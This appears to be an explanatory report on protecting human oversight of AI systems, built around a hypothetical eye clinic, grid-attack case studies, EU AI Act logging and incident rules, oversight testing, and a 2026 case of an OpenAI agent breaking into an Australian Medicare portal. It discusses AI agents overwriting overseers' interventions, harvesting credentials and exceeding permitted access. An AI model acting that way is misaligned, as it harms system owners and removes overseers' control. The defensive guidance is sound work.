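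On 23 December 2015, operators at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine lost the ability to control their equipment. Outsiders took it over and cut power to about 225,000 customers, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a US programme on the security of industrial equipment, reports that the outage lasted several hours and affected more than 50 substations.

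The attackers wiped some of the companies' computers, including, in at least one case, screens for viewing and operating substation equipment. They also disabled devices that connected substations to the control network. The operators had to switch to manual mode, according to SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the electricity industry's centre for sharing security information. All three companies were still operating under constraints when the US team reported after its visit.

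The team could not examine the technical evidence independently, so its account relies heavily on interviews with staff. Many of the interviews supported one another, and the team also found documents that agreed with them.

### A second source and an alert for silence

A second source of information can reveal that the first is wrong. The doctor could open one random scan a day on the scanner's own screen and compare it with the image on her workstation. This would take three minutes a day, or 12.5 hours a year. If someone falsified one scan in ten, she would have an 88% chance of finding a falsified scan within 20 working days. But if they falsified only one patient's scan, she would have a one in 40 chance of picking it.

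The second source must not share the weaknesses of the first. FirstEnergy lost both servers behind its control-room software, and the alarms still didn't work after the restart. Similarly, if two workstations load images from the same archive, a false scan in that archive would appear on both.

Staff also have to take disagreements between sources seriously. The Ohio operator had a second source on the telephone, but he trusted his own tools. The clinic could require staff to treat both sources as suspect until someone finds out which is wrong. This takes time, and most disagreements will have a harmless cause, such as a scan that arrived late.

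To reveal its own failure, a monitoring tool can send a signal every minute to a separate device, which sounds an alarm after five minutes without one. At FirstEnergy, this would have alerted staff at about 14:19, about 46 minutes before the first of the three power lines failed. The signal would have had to come from the alarm software itself, because a signal from the server would have looked normal again at 15:08, while the alarms were still not working.

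A test case checks more of the alert process than a signal does. Each morning, the clinic could feed the warning tool an old scan that the AI system had misread and check that an alert reaches the doctor's screen. Staff would have to keep the test case out of patients' records. They should also run it after every repair and tell the doctor which functions were down and for how long.

Alerts triggered by silence also create false alarms. If the clinic's network fails for more than five minutes twice a week, staff will get about 100 false alarms a year and may start to ignore them. Waiting ten minutes before sounding the alarm would reduce that number, but the doctor could then rely on a broken tool for longer.

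### A stop path outside the AI system

A stop command should not have to pass through the system it is meant to stop. Ditz and colleagues warn that an AI system that had gained excessive rights could overwrite its overseers' interventions. In the clinic, the safety officer's stop control could make the referral office's software reject all AI outputs, whatever the AI system was doing. If that failed, staff could unplug the AI system's network cable. For an agent, an administrator could block its account at every service it uses, so that its requests would fail even if it kept running.

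The stop path also needs its own power supply, network connection and login. Otherwise, one failure could disable both the AI system's normal controls and the emergency stop. CISA advises organisations to plan how they would operate safely or shut down if their control system were actively working against them. An organisation that depends on an AI system could test its stop path under the same assumption.

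Apart from the extra equipment, the main drawback is needless stops. If the clinic suspends the AI system for a day, the doctor reads 26 scans unaided and postpones 14. Her unaided error rate is 8%, so the 26 scans would have about 1.3 more wrong results than with the AI system and her normal review. With four needless stops a year, the clinic would postpone 56 scans and have about five more wrong results.

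By comparison, falsified information that cuts the doctor's hit rate to 10% adds about one wrong result a day, so a needless one-day stop does roughly as much harm as one day of falsification. Stopping on suspicion can still be worthwhile because falsification may continue for months if nobody investigates.

An agent's operator can also have it pause when the monitoring signal has been missing for a set time. An agent that acts every two seconds would take 30 unmonitored actions if the limit were 60 seconds, but only two or three if it were 5 seconds. However, a shorter limit causes more pauses, because brief interruptions are more common than long ones. If the signal disappeared for 5 seconds ten times a day and each restart took ten minutes, an agent with the 5-second limit would lose 100 minutes of work a day. A longer limit is reasonable if the agent only drafts letters, but not if it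 also sends them.

### Logs that the AI system cannot alter

A log should stay accurate even if someone whose actions it records wants to hide them. Ditz and colleagues point out that a bribed overseer could alter the log to conceal forbidden actions, so the doctor and the safety officer should not be able to change the record of their own work.

An AI agent with access to logs or credentials could also weaken its own oversight. The clinic should therefore give each agent its own account, without permission to change logs, read overseers' credentials, adjust alerts, approve its own requests or disable the stop control. If an agent summarises logs for the safety officer, it can work from a copy. Separate permissions are less convenient, because a person has to repair the logging software even when an agent could do it faster.

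The AI system can send its log entries to a separate computer that adds new entries at the end of the log and accepts no commands to change earlier ones. Numbering the entries consecutively makes missing ones visible. Each entry can also include a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that altering an old entry produces a mismatch. Someone who controlled the log computer could recalculate all the fingerprints, but if the clinic had stored each day's last fingerprint somewhere else, it would notice the change.

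These measures protect an entry after it reaches the log, but they do not ensure that it is accurate. If the AI system logs that it sent "disease" to the referral office, it may have sent something else. The office's software should keep its own record of the diagnoses it receives, so that the safety officer can compare it with the log. The log should also record what the display showed the doctor. Otherwise, nobody could tell later whether she overlooked the fluid or it never appeared.

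ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, acknowledges that logging adds complexity and cost and can slow the AI system down. It also requires the system's documentation to specify how the system handles failures, such as when the log runs out of memory. If logging fails, the retinal system could continue for the rest of the day while staff note the cases on paper, but an agent that changes thousands of records should stop, because nobody could reconstruct its work from memory.

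Storing retinal scans in the log would give thieves another collection of personal data to steal. The clinic can reduce this risk by logging each scan's number and digital fingerprint and leaving the image in the archive.

### Encryption, one-way links and component inventories

According to Ditz and colleagues, an attacker on the network can fairly easily read or change unencrypted data passing between the AI system and the doctor. They recommend encrypting stored data as well. The encrypted connection should also verify the sender and detect changes, because secrecy alone does not guarantee that a message is genuine. But an expired or lost key can lock the doctor out of the data, so the clinic needs a secure spare key and a warning before a key expires.

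Encryption does not help if the information is already false when it is sent. Ditz and colleagues give the example of a patient who wears contact lenses designed to mislead the AI system. An encrypted connection would deliver the misleading scan unchanged.

For screens that only need to show data, CISA recommends hardware that physically restricts data to one direction, rather than a read-only software setting. If the safety officer received her statistics through such a link, an intruder on her computer could not use it to reach the AI system. She could not use it to suspend the system either, so she would need a separate way to stop it.

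A component inventory lists the software, models and training data in a system, with their versions and suppliers. If a supplier announces a flaw in an image viewer, the clinic can use the inventory to find which workstations run it. It can also show that two supposedly independent screens depend on the same component. A system with 60 components that each change four times a year needs 240 inventory updates a year, or about one per working day, so the vendor should supply the list in a form that software can update. An outdated inventory may be worse than none if staff use it to rule out a flaw.

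### What Articles 12 and 15 require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified. They must also help the provider monitor the system after it is on the market and help the deployer monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, the logs must include at least the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

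Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for the eye clinic, because missed disease can go unnoticed for longer.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy level in the instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups or fail-safe plans. The system must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the safeguards must address manipulated training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

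Both articles apply to the AI system the provider supplies. The clinic's network, workstations and referral software may lie outside that system, so the provider can comply while the doctor's oversight remains insecure. Articles 12 and 15 are in the same group of requirements as Article 14, so they apply from the same dates.

### The draft standards on logging

The European draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, is in the same series as the draft on human oversight. It entered its enquiry stage on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. For the purposes of Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet this definition without showing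 what a doctor using the system saw, so a clinic that wants to investigate its own oversight may need to record more.

The draft ties some requirements to the kind of harm involved. If the harm is irreversible, the logs must be kept until someone can identify it and trace its cause, which could take years for missed eye disease.

The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is closer to completion. Smith, who writes about AI standards, reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that it had reached the final-draft stage by 5 June but that neither standard was finished. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) also lists the European version as a final draft. The earlier ISO/IEC draft covers the technical side of logging, including time stamps, access to logs and events that arise from human oversight. It gives a user's override of the AI system as an example of a possible log entry.

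The European standard builds on the international one and relates it to the AI Act. According to VDE, it is meant to become a harmonised standard. If the EU cites it in its Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Until then, providers can use the drafts to plan their logging but cannot claim that presumption.

### A set response when oversight is lost

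Even well-protected tools will sometimes fail, and overseers then need to know whether to halt the AI system, restrict it or continue the work manually. After 15:42, FirstEnergy's staff had to decide during an emergency whether to fully restart the control-room software. They decided against it, perhaps rightly, because the grid was already precarious and they worried about how long the restart would take and how few tools they would have in the meantime.

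An organisation can decide in advance what to do if oversight fails by comparing the harm from stopping with the harm from continuing without oversight. An agent that manages patients' appointments should halt, because late appointment letters do less harm than thousands of unchecked changes. Staff would then have to phone patients with urgent appointments. An electricity company usually cannot shut down the grid while it repairs its monitoring screens, so it needs people who can operate substations manually. Keeping enough trained staff for dozens of substations is expensive, especially if the company rarely needs them.

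The choice is harder for the eye clinic. Passing on unreviewed AI output for a few days does little harm if the AI system is working normally, but whatever disabled the oversight tools may also have affected the system. Suppose a compromised system would be wrong on half of all scans instead of 4%. A doctor reading the scans unaided, and getting 8% wrong, would then be more accurate on average than the AI if the chance of a compromise were above about 9%. The clinic is unlikely to know this chance on the first day, and passing on unreviewed output would also mean asking the doctor to sign reports that nobody had checked.

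If the doctor can still view the original images, restricting the AI system is a reasonable compromise. The clinic could use the AI output only to decide which 26 of the day's 40 scans she reads first. A wrong output might make a patient wait, but no diagnosis would depend on it. The other 14 scans would have to wait, so the clinic also needs an agreement with another clinic to read them if the fault lasts more than a day or two.

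## Testing oversight and responding when it is compromised

A clinic can have good screens, secure logins and a plan for failures without knowing how many AI errors its doctor catches. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check oversight against rules such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor can work through a checklist, or researchers can run experiments with the people who oversee the system.

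### Checklists and experiments

A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had adequate training, knows she has been told about automation bias, and has a stop button. An auditor could probably check these items at the eye clinic in a morning. Gaube and colleagues designed their template for auditors and regulators as well as deployers, so a completed template could supply more items. Checklists are good at revealing what is missing, such as a stop button, without an experiment. But a ticked box doesn't show that the doctor would press the button in time. Langer and colleagues add that such a list has no natural end, because an auditor could also check each of the overseer's skills or the maximum length of her shifts.

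In an experiment, overseers monitor an AI system for a set period while researchers record which wrong outputs the overseers detect and whether they intervene correctly. Researchers can also compare two versions of the oversight tools. Experiments give direct evidence of effectiveness, but planning them and interpreting the results requires training in psychology or human-computer interaction. The findings may not apply to another workplace, and a software update or a change of staff may make them outdated.

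Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the result is unclear. That would save money, but the eye clinic might pass every item on the checklist even though its doctor misses most of the errors. It seems better to use the checklist to rule out arrangements that cannot work, and then run at least a small experiment on any that pass. A vendor that sells to hundreds of clinics can afford larger experiments than any single clinic can.

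Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its choices afterwards. The clinic can guard against this by writing down the pass criteria before testing starts.

### A test plan for the clinic

| Test | What the clinic does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Mixes 40 AI outputs that are known to be wrong into the doctor's work | Hit rate |
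| Review of overrides | Has a second expert reread every scan on which the doctor overrode the AI output | False override rate |
| Stop drill | Simulates a fault without warning | Time from the first sign to the safe state |
| Loss of monitoring | Disconnects the warning tool or a data feed | Time until staff notice and switch to the fallback |
| Security test | Hires an independent team to attack the oversight tools | What the team can see or change, and whether anyone notices |

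To create the inserted errors, the clinic could adapt a procedure from *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which tests how well people and AI systems check scientific work. The paper's example comes from organic chemistry, and it notes that the procedure would need validation with clinical cases before use in patient care. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified reference copy, introduces one known change, and records the conditions and the time. In the clinic, two specialists could agree on a diagnosis without seeing any AI output. The tester would then pair the scan with a wrong output and record how long the doctor's queue was when she reviewed it.

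The best test errors are ones the AI system has actually made, because invented errors may be easier to spot. The tester can use old scans under invented names that the referral office's software rejects, so that no wrong diagnosis reaches a patient. But no patient is there to mention seeing bent lines, so the test covers only the doctor's reading of the scan and the record. The doctor should know that the clinic runs such tests, but not when. If the results affected her pay, she would have a reason to look for test cases instead of errors.

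The same test can help the clinic choose a system, because two systems with similar accuracy may need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### What 30 out of 40 shows

If the doctor catches 30 of the 40 inserted errors, her measured hit rate is 75%. Because 40 is a small sample, her true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for a proportion and works well for small samples. With *p* as the measured rate, *n* as the number of errors and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

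(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 30 errors caught out of 40, this gives an interval of about 60% to 86%. If the doctor's false override rate stays at 2%, her review breaks even at 48%, so the whole interval is above break-even. She would also have passed with 26 errors caught, but not with 25, because the interval would then have included 48%. Halving the interval's width would take about 160 inserted errors.

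The clinic can measure the false override rate from the doctor's ordinary work. In 25 working days, she reviews 1,000 scans and overrides about 49 outputs. A second expert can reread those 49 scans in about five hours, at six minutes each. If 19 of the overrides were wrong, her false override rate would be 19 out of about 960 correct outputs, or 2%, with an interval from 1.3% to 3.1%. If both her hit rate and her false override rate were at the unfavourable ends of their intervals, 60% and 3.1%, she would correct 240 errors a year and introduce almost 300. That combination is unlikely, but the clinic can't rule out that her review does more harm than good.

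Results for single types of error are much less certain. If eight of the 40 inserted errors were missed cases of macular degeneration and the doctor caught six, the interval would run from 41% to 93%. A clinic that worries most about one disease should therefore insert more errors involving that disease.

### Why frequent errors flatter the result

The clinic could save time by inserting all 40 errors in one week. But with 200 ordinary scans that week, one AI output in five would be wrong instead of one in 25. The doctor would soon notice more mistakes, look harder, and override the system on less suspicion. Researchers who study visual search, such as screening luggage for weapons, have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

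A doctor who normally catches 75% of errors might catch 90% in such a week, or 36 out of 40. The clinic would then overestimate her usual hit rate. Her false override rate would probably rise too, so the clinic should measure it during the test as well as before. If the clinic inserts one error every second working day, the share of wrong outputs rises only from 4% to about 5%, but the test takes 16 weeks.

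*Known Good, Known Bad* also recommends comparing a neutral condition with an explicit request to audit. The clinic could insert 20 errors into the doctor's ordinary work and another 20 into a session where it asks her to look for mistakes. If she caught 12 during ordinary work and 18 when asked to look, she could probably recognise most errors but was overlooking some of them on a normal day. More time per scan would then help more than more training.

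### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Override rates are easier to collect than hit rates, because the software already counts how often the doctor changes an output. If she overrides only 1% of outputs, the AI system may be excellent, or she may be accepting nearly everything. Both explanations fit the same 100 overrides a year:

| | Accurate system | Inattentive doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs | 100 | 400 |
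| Errors she corrects | 90 | 90 |
| Correct outputs she wrongly changes | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong results left | 20 | 320 |

A second expert could tell the two cases apart by rereading outputs the doctor accepted. In a sample of 200, he would expect to find about six wrong ones if she was inattentive and usually none if the system was accurate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the outputs overseers agreed with for this reason. It also suggests that overseers give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, although the doctor would have to write about 38 such reasons a day.

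Approval records, like signatures, don't show how carefully anyone looked. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, therefore distinguishes between the control a policy describes, the mechanism that carries it out, and the evidence that the mechanism worked in a given case.

The clinic can also learn from errors discovered later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record what kind of human review each piece of AI-generated research received, then report what share had defects and how long people took to discover them, grouped by severity. In the clinic, such a record would cover real errors affecting real patients, unlike tests with inserted errors. But it would be slow and incomplete, since missed diseases are discovered late or not at all.

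### Drills and the security test

Timing in a stop drill should start when the first sign of the fault becomes available, even if nobody notices it for an hour, and end when the system reaches its safe state. For the retinal system, that means every workstation rejects new AI outputs and staff have a list of unfinished cases.

The clinic should pay attention to the slowest drill as well as the average. With the AI agent described earlier, nine drills of 68 seconds and one of 608 seconds, held while the overseer is at lunch, would average only about two minutes. The clinic should therefore run some drills at lunchtime, at night and during a change of shift. Ten successes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that at least 74% of stops would be in time. To show this for at least 90% of stops, the clinic would need 29 successes in a row.

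To test how staff respond to a loss of monitoring, someone disconnects a feed and records when they notice and what they do next. The clinic should hold back the affected reports until the test is over, and reconnect the feed after a fixed time even if nobody has noticed. Drills for a system that can't stop safely during normal use, such as a moving car, need a simulator or a test track.

The security test needs written permission from the clinic and from any company that hosts its systems. The permission should name the systems, methods and dates, and a person who can end the test at any time. The testers could try to change the report of an invented patient, or phone the IT department and ask for the doctor's replacement key. The clinic shouldn't let them bribe or threaten anyone, but the role-play exercises that Ditz and colleagues recommend can partly test how staff would respond. Ditz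 and colleagues also warn that an AI agent could use its tools to find an overseer's credentials. The clinic can test for this by leaving a decoy password within the agent's reach and checking whether the agent uses it. If AI agents carry out the attack themselves, someone has to confine them to the agreed systems, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation.

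A test may find nothing only because the testers ran out of time or ideas. Ditz and colleagues recommend continuous testing because software keeps changing after release.

### Responding to a breach, step by step

Suppose the safety officer discovers that somebody has been falsifying what the doctor sees on her screen. The clinic could respond in this order:

1. Halt or restrict the AI system, so that no further diagnosis depends on oversight that may not work.
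2. Revoke access. The IT administrator blocks every account the attacker may have used and ends all open sessions at the same moment, because blocking them one by one would warn him. Before anyone repairs a computer, the administrator copies its contents and logs as evidence.
3. Hand oversight to a clean channel. The doctor reads scans on the scanner's own screen if the attacker could not reach it, and logs in with a new key. Staff discuss the response by phone, since the attacker may be reading their email.
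4. Date the breach, using records that the attacker could not change.
5. Review the decisions that the doctor made during the breach.
6. Inform the people affected, starting with patients who need treatment.
7. Restore service only after a test.

Some of these steps overlap. A patient whose scan clearly shows untreated disease needs a call the same day, and legal deadlines may pass before the review is complete.

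Investigators sometimes prefer to watch an intruder for a while to learn what he wants. At the clinic, each day of falsified information could add about one wrong result, so watching him is defensible only if the AI system has already stopped and he can't alter any more reports.

The review in step 5 depends on whether the breach made oversight less accurate, stopped it, or turned it into a means of harm. If the doctor's corrections never reached the referral office, staff can find them in her records and resend them. If someone used her account, the clinic has to check both the reports she appears to have changed and those she accepted.

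### Reviewing 600 scans

Say that the first falsified scan is 11 working days old, but the attacker first logged in 15 working days ago. The clinic should start the review from the earlier date, because he may have altered scans that nobody has found yet. At 40 scans a day, the review would cover 600 scans and take 60 hours at six minutes each. One doctor with four hours a day would need 15 working days, and two would need eight. Each additional week the review might have to go back would add 200 scans and 20 hours.

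The clinic can work out when the breach happened only if it has already stored the evidence. Ditz and colleagues say that an intrusion detection system should store its data in enough detail and for long enough. If the clinic deletes the data after a week, it may have to go back to the last software installation it knows was clean.

If the falsified information cut the doctor's hit rate to 10%, the 600 reports would contain about 33 wrong results instead of the usual 18. Rereading a random 100 would save 50 hours and give a rough idea of the damage, but would miss about 28 wrong results. Rereading all 600 is better, starting with reports that say "no disease" for patients who had symptoms.

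The reviewer should be someone other than the doctor and should use the scanner's original images. He will make mistakes too. If he misreads 8% of scans, he will dispute about 30 of the wrong reports but also about 45 of the correct ones, so a third doctor should settle each disagreement before the clinic changes a diagnosis.

Before restoring the AI system, the clinic can repeat a stop drill, cut the monitoring feed again and check that the attacker's method no longer works. It should also insert a few known errors and see how many the doctor catches. Ten errors would be too few to measure precisely how often she catches them, but if she catches only one or two, something is still wrong.

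### Whom the clinic has to notify

| Rule | Who notifies whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The clinic notifies the data protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware | 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 34 | The clinic notifies patients if the risk to them is likely to be high | Without undue delay | 25 May 2018 |
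| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer notifies the provider of a serious incident, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider notifies the market surveillance authority of a serious incident | Immediately after establishing a likely link to the AI system, and within 15 days of becoming aware | In practice, the same dates as Article 26 |

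The GDPR's 72-hour deadline includes weekends, so if the clinic becomes aware of a breach on Friday at 16:00, it has until Monday at 16:00 to report it. It can send an incomplete notice and add the rest later, but it must give reasons if it is late. Data protection authorities generally treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been breached, so the clinic can't wait until it has reviewed all 600 scans. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only for high-risk breaches, so clinics should check the current text.

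Altering data also counts as a breach, so the clinic may have to give notice of falsified scans even if no outsider read them. The clinic must record every personal data breach, including those it doesn't report. If the vendor processes patients' data on the clinic's behalf, it must report any breach it discovers to the clinic without undue delay. If stolen data was strongly encrypted and the thief doesn't have the key, the clinic may not have to notify patients.

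The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system's failure leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73, as adopted in 2024, shortens the reporting deadline to ten days after a death, and to two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The 2026 amendments postponed rules on system design but not Article 73. Because the article covers only high-risk systems, however, it should have little effect before those rules apply.

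For medical devices, Article 73 covers only violations of fundamental-rights law. If a fault in the retinal system blinds a patient, the manufacturer has to report it under the EU's medical device rules. Those rules already apply, and they also set general limits of 15 days, or ten after a death. An attack on the doctor's workstation may not count as a failure of the AI system if the system's output was correct. The clinic would then have to rely on the GDPR and any security law that covers it, such as the EU's NIS2 directive, which requires many larger health providers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident.

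### The Medicare portal incident of 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal belongs to Services Australia, a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents the government later gave to parliament. All times are Australian Eastern Standard Time.

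| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, which had the task of researching medical spending, enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident during a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 14:12 | Security staff find the email in their daily check of the inbox |
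| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, inform the Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency, and take the portal offline at 18:00 |
| 19 September | The responsible minister's team informs the Prime Minister's office, and Australia's AI Safety Institute learns of the incident |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the incident and another 29 to report it. Services Australia then took about five and a half days to take the portal offline, and the email went unread for almost 36 hours of that time. The Prime Minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email. Some reports date the break-in to 18 June and its detection to 11 August, probably because of the time difference.

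OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident later in September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that he announced a taskforce to review how the government handles such incidents, and a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate. The minister responsible for Services Australia asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected government site.

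On 12 October, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting. He also said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to notify New South Wales of another case of unauthorised access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

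On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its own review and called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It did not publish the review's findings. The third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Infobae and other outlets reported that companies would have to disclose such incidents immediately, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published recommendations create no new duty and set no start date.
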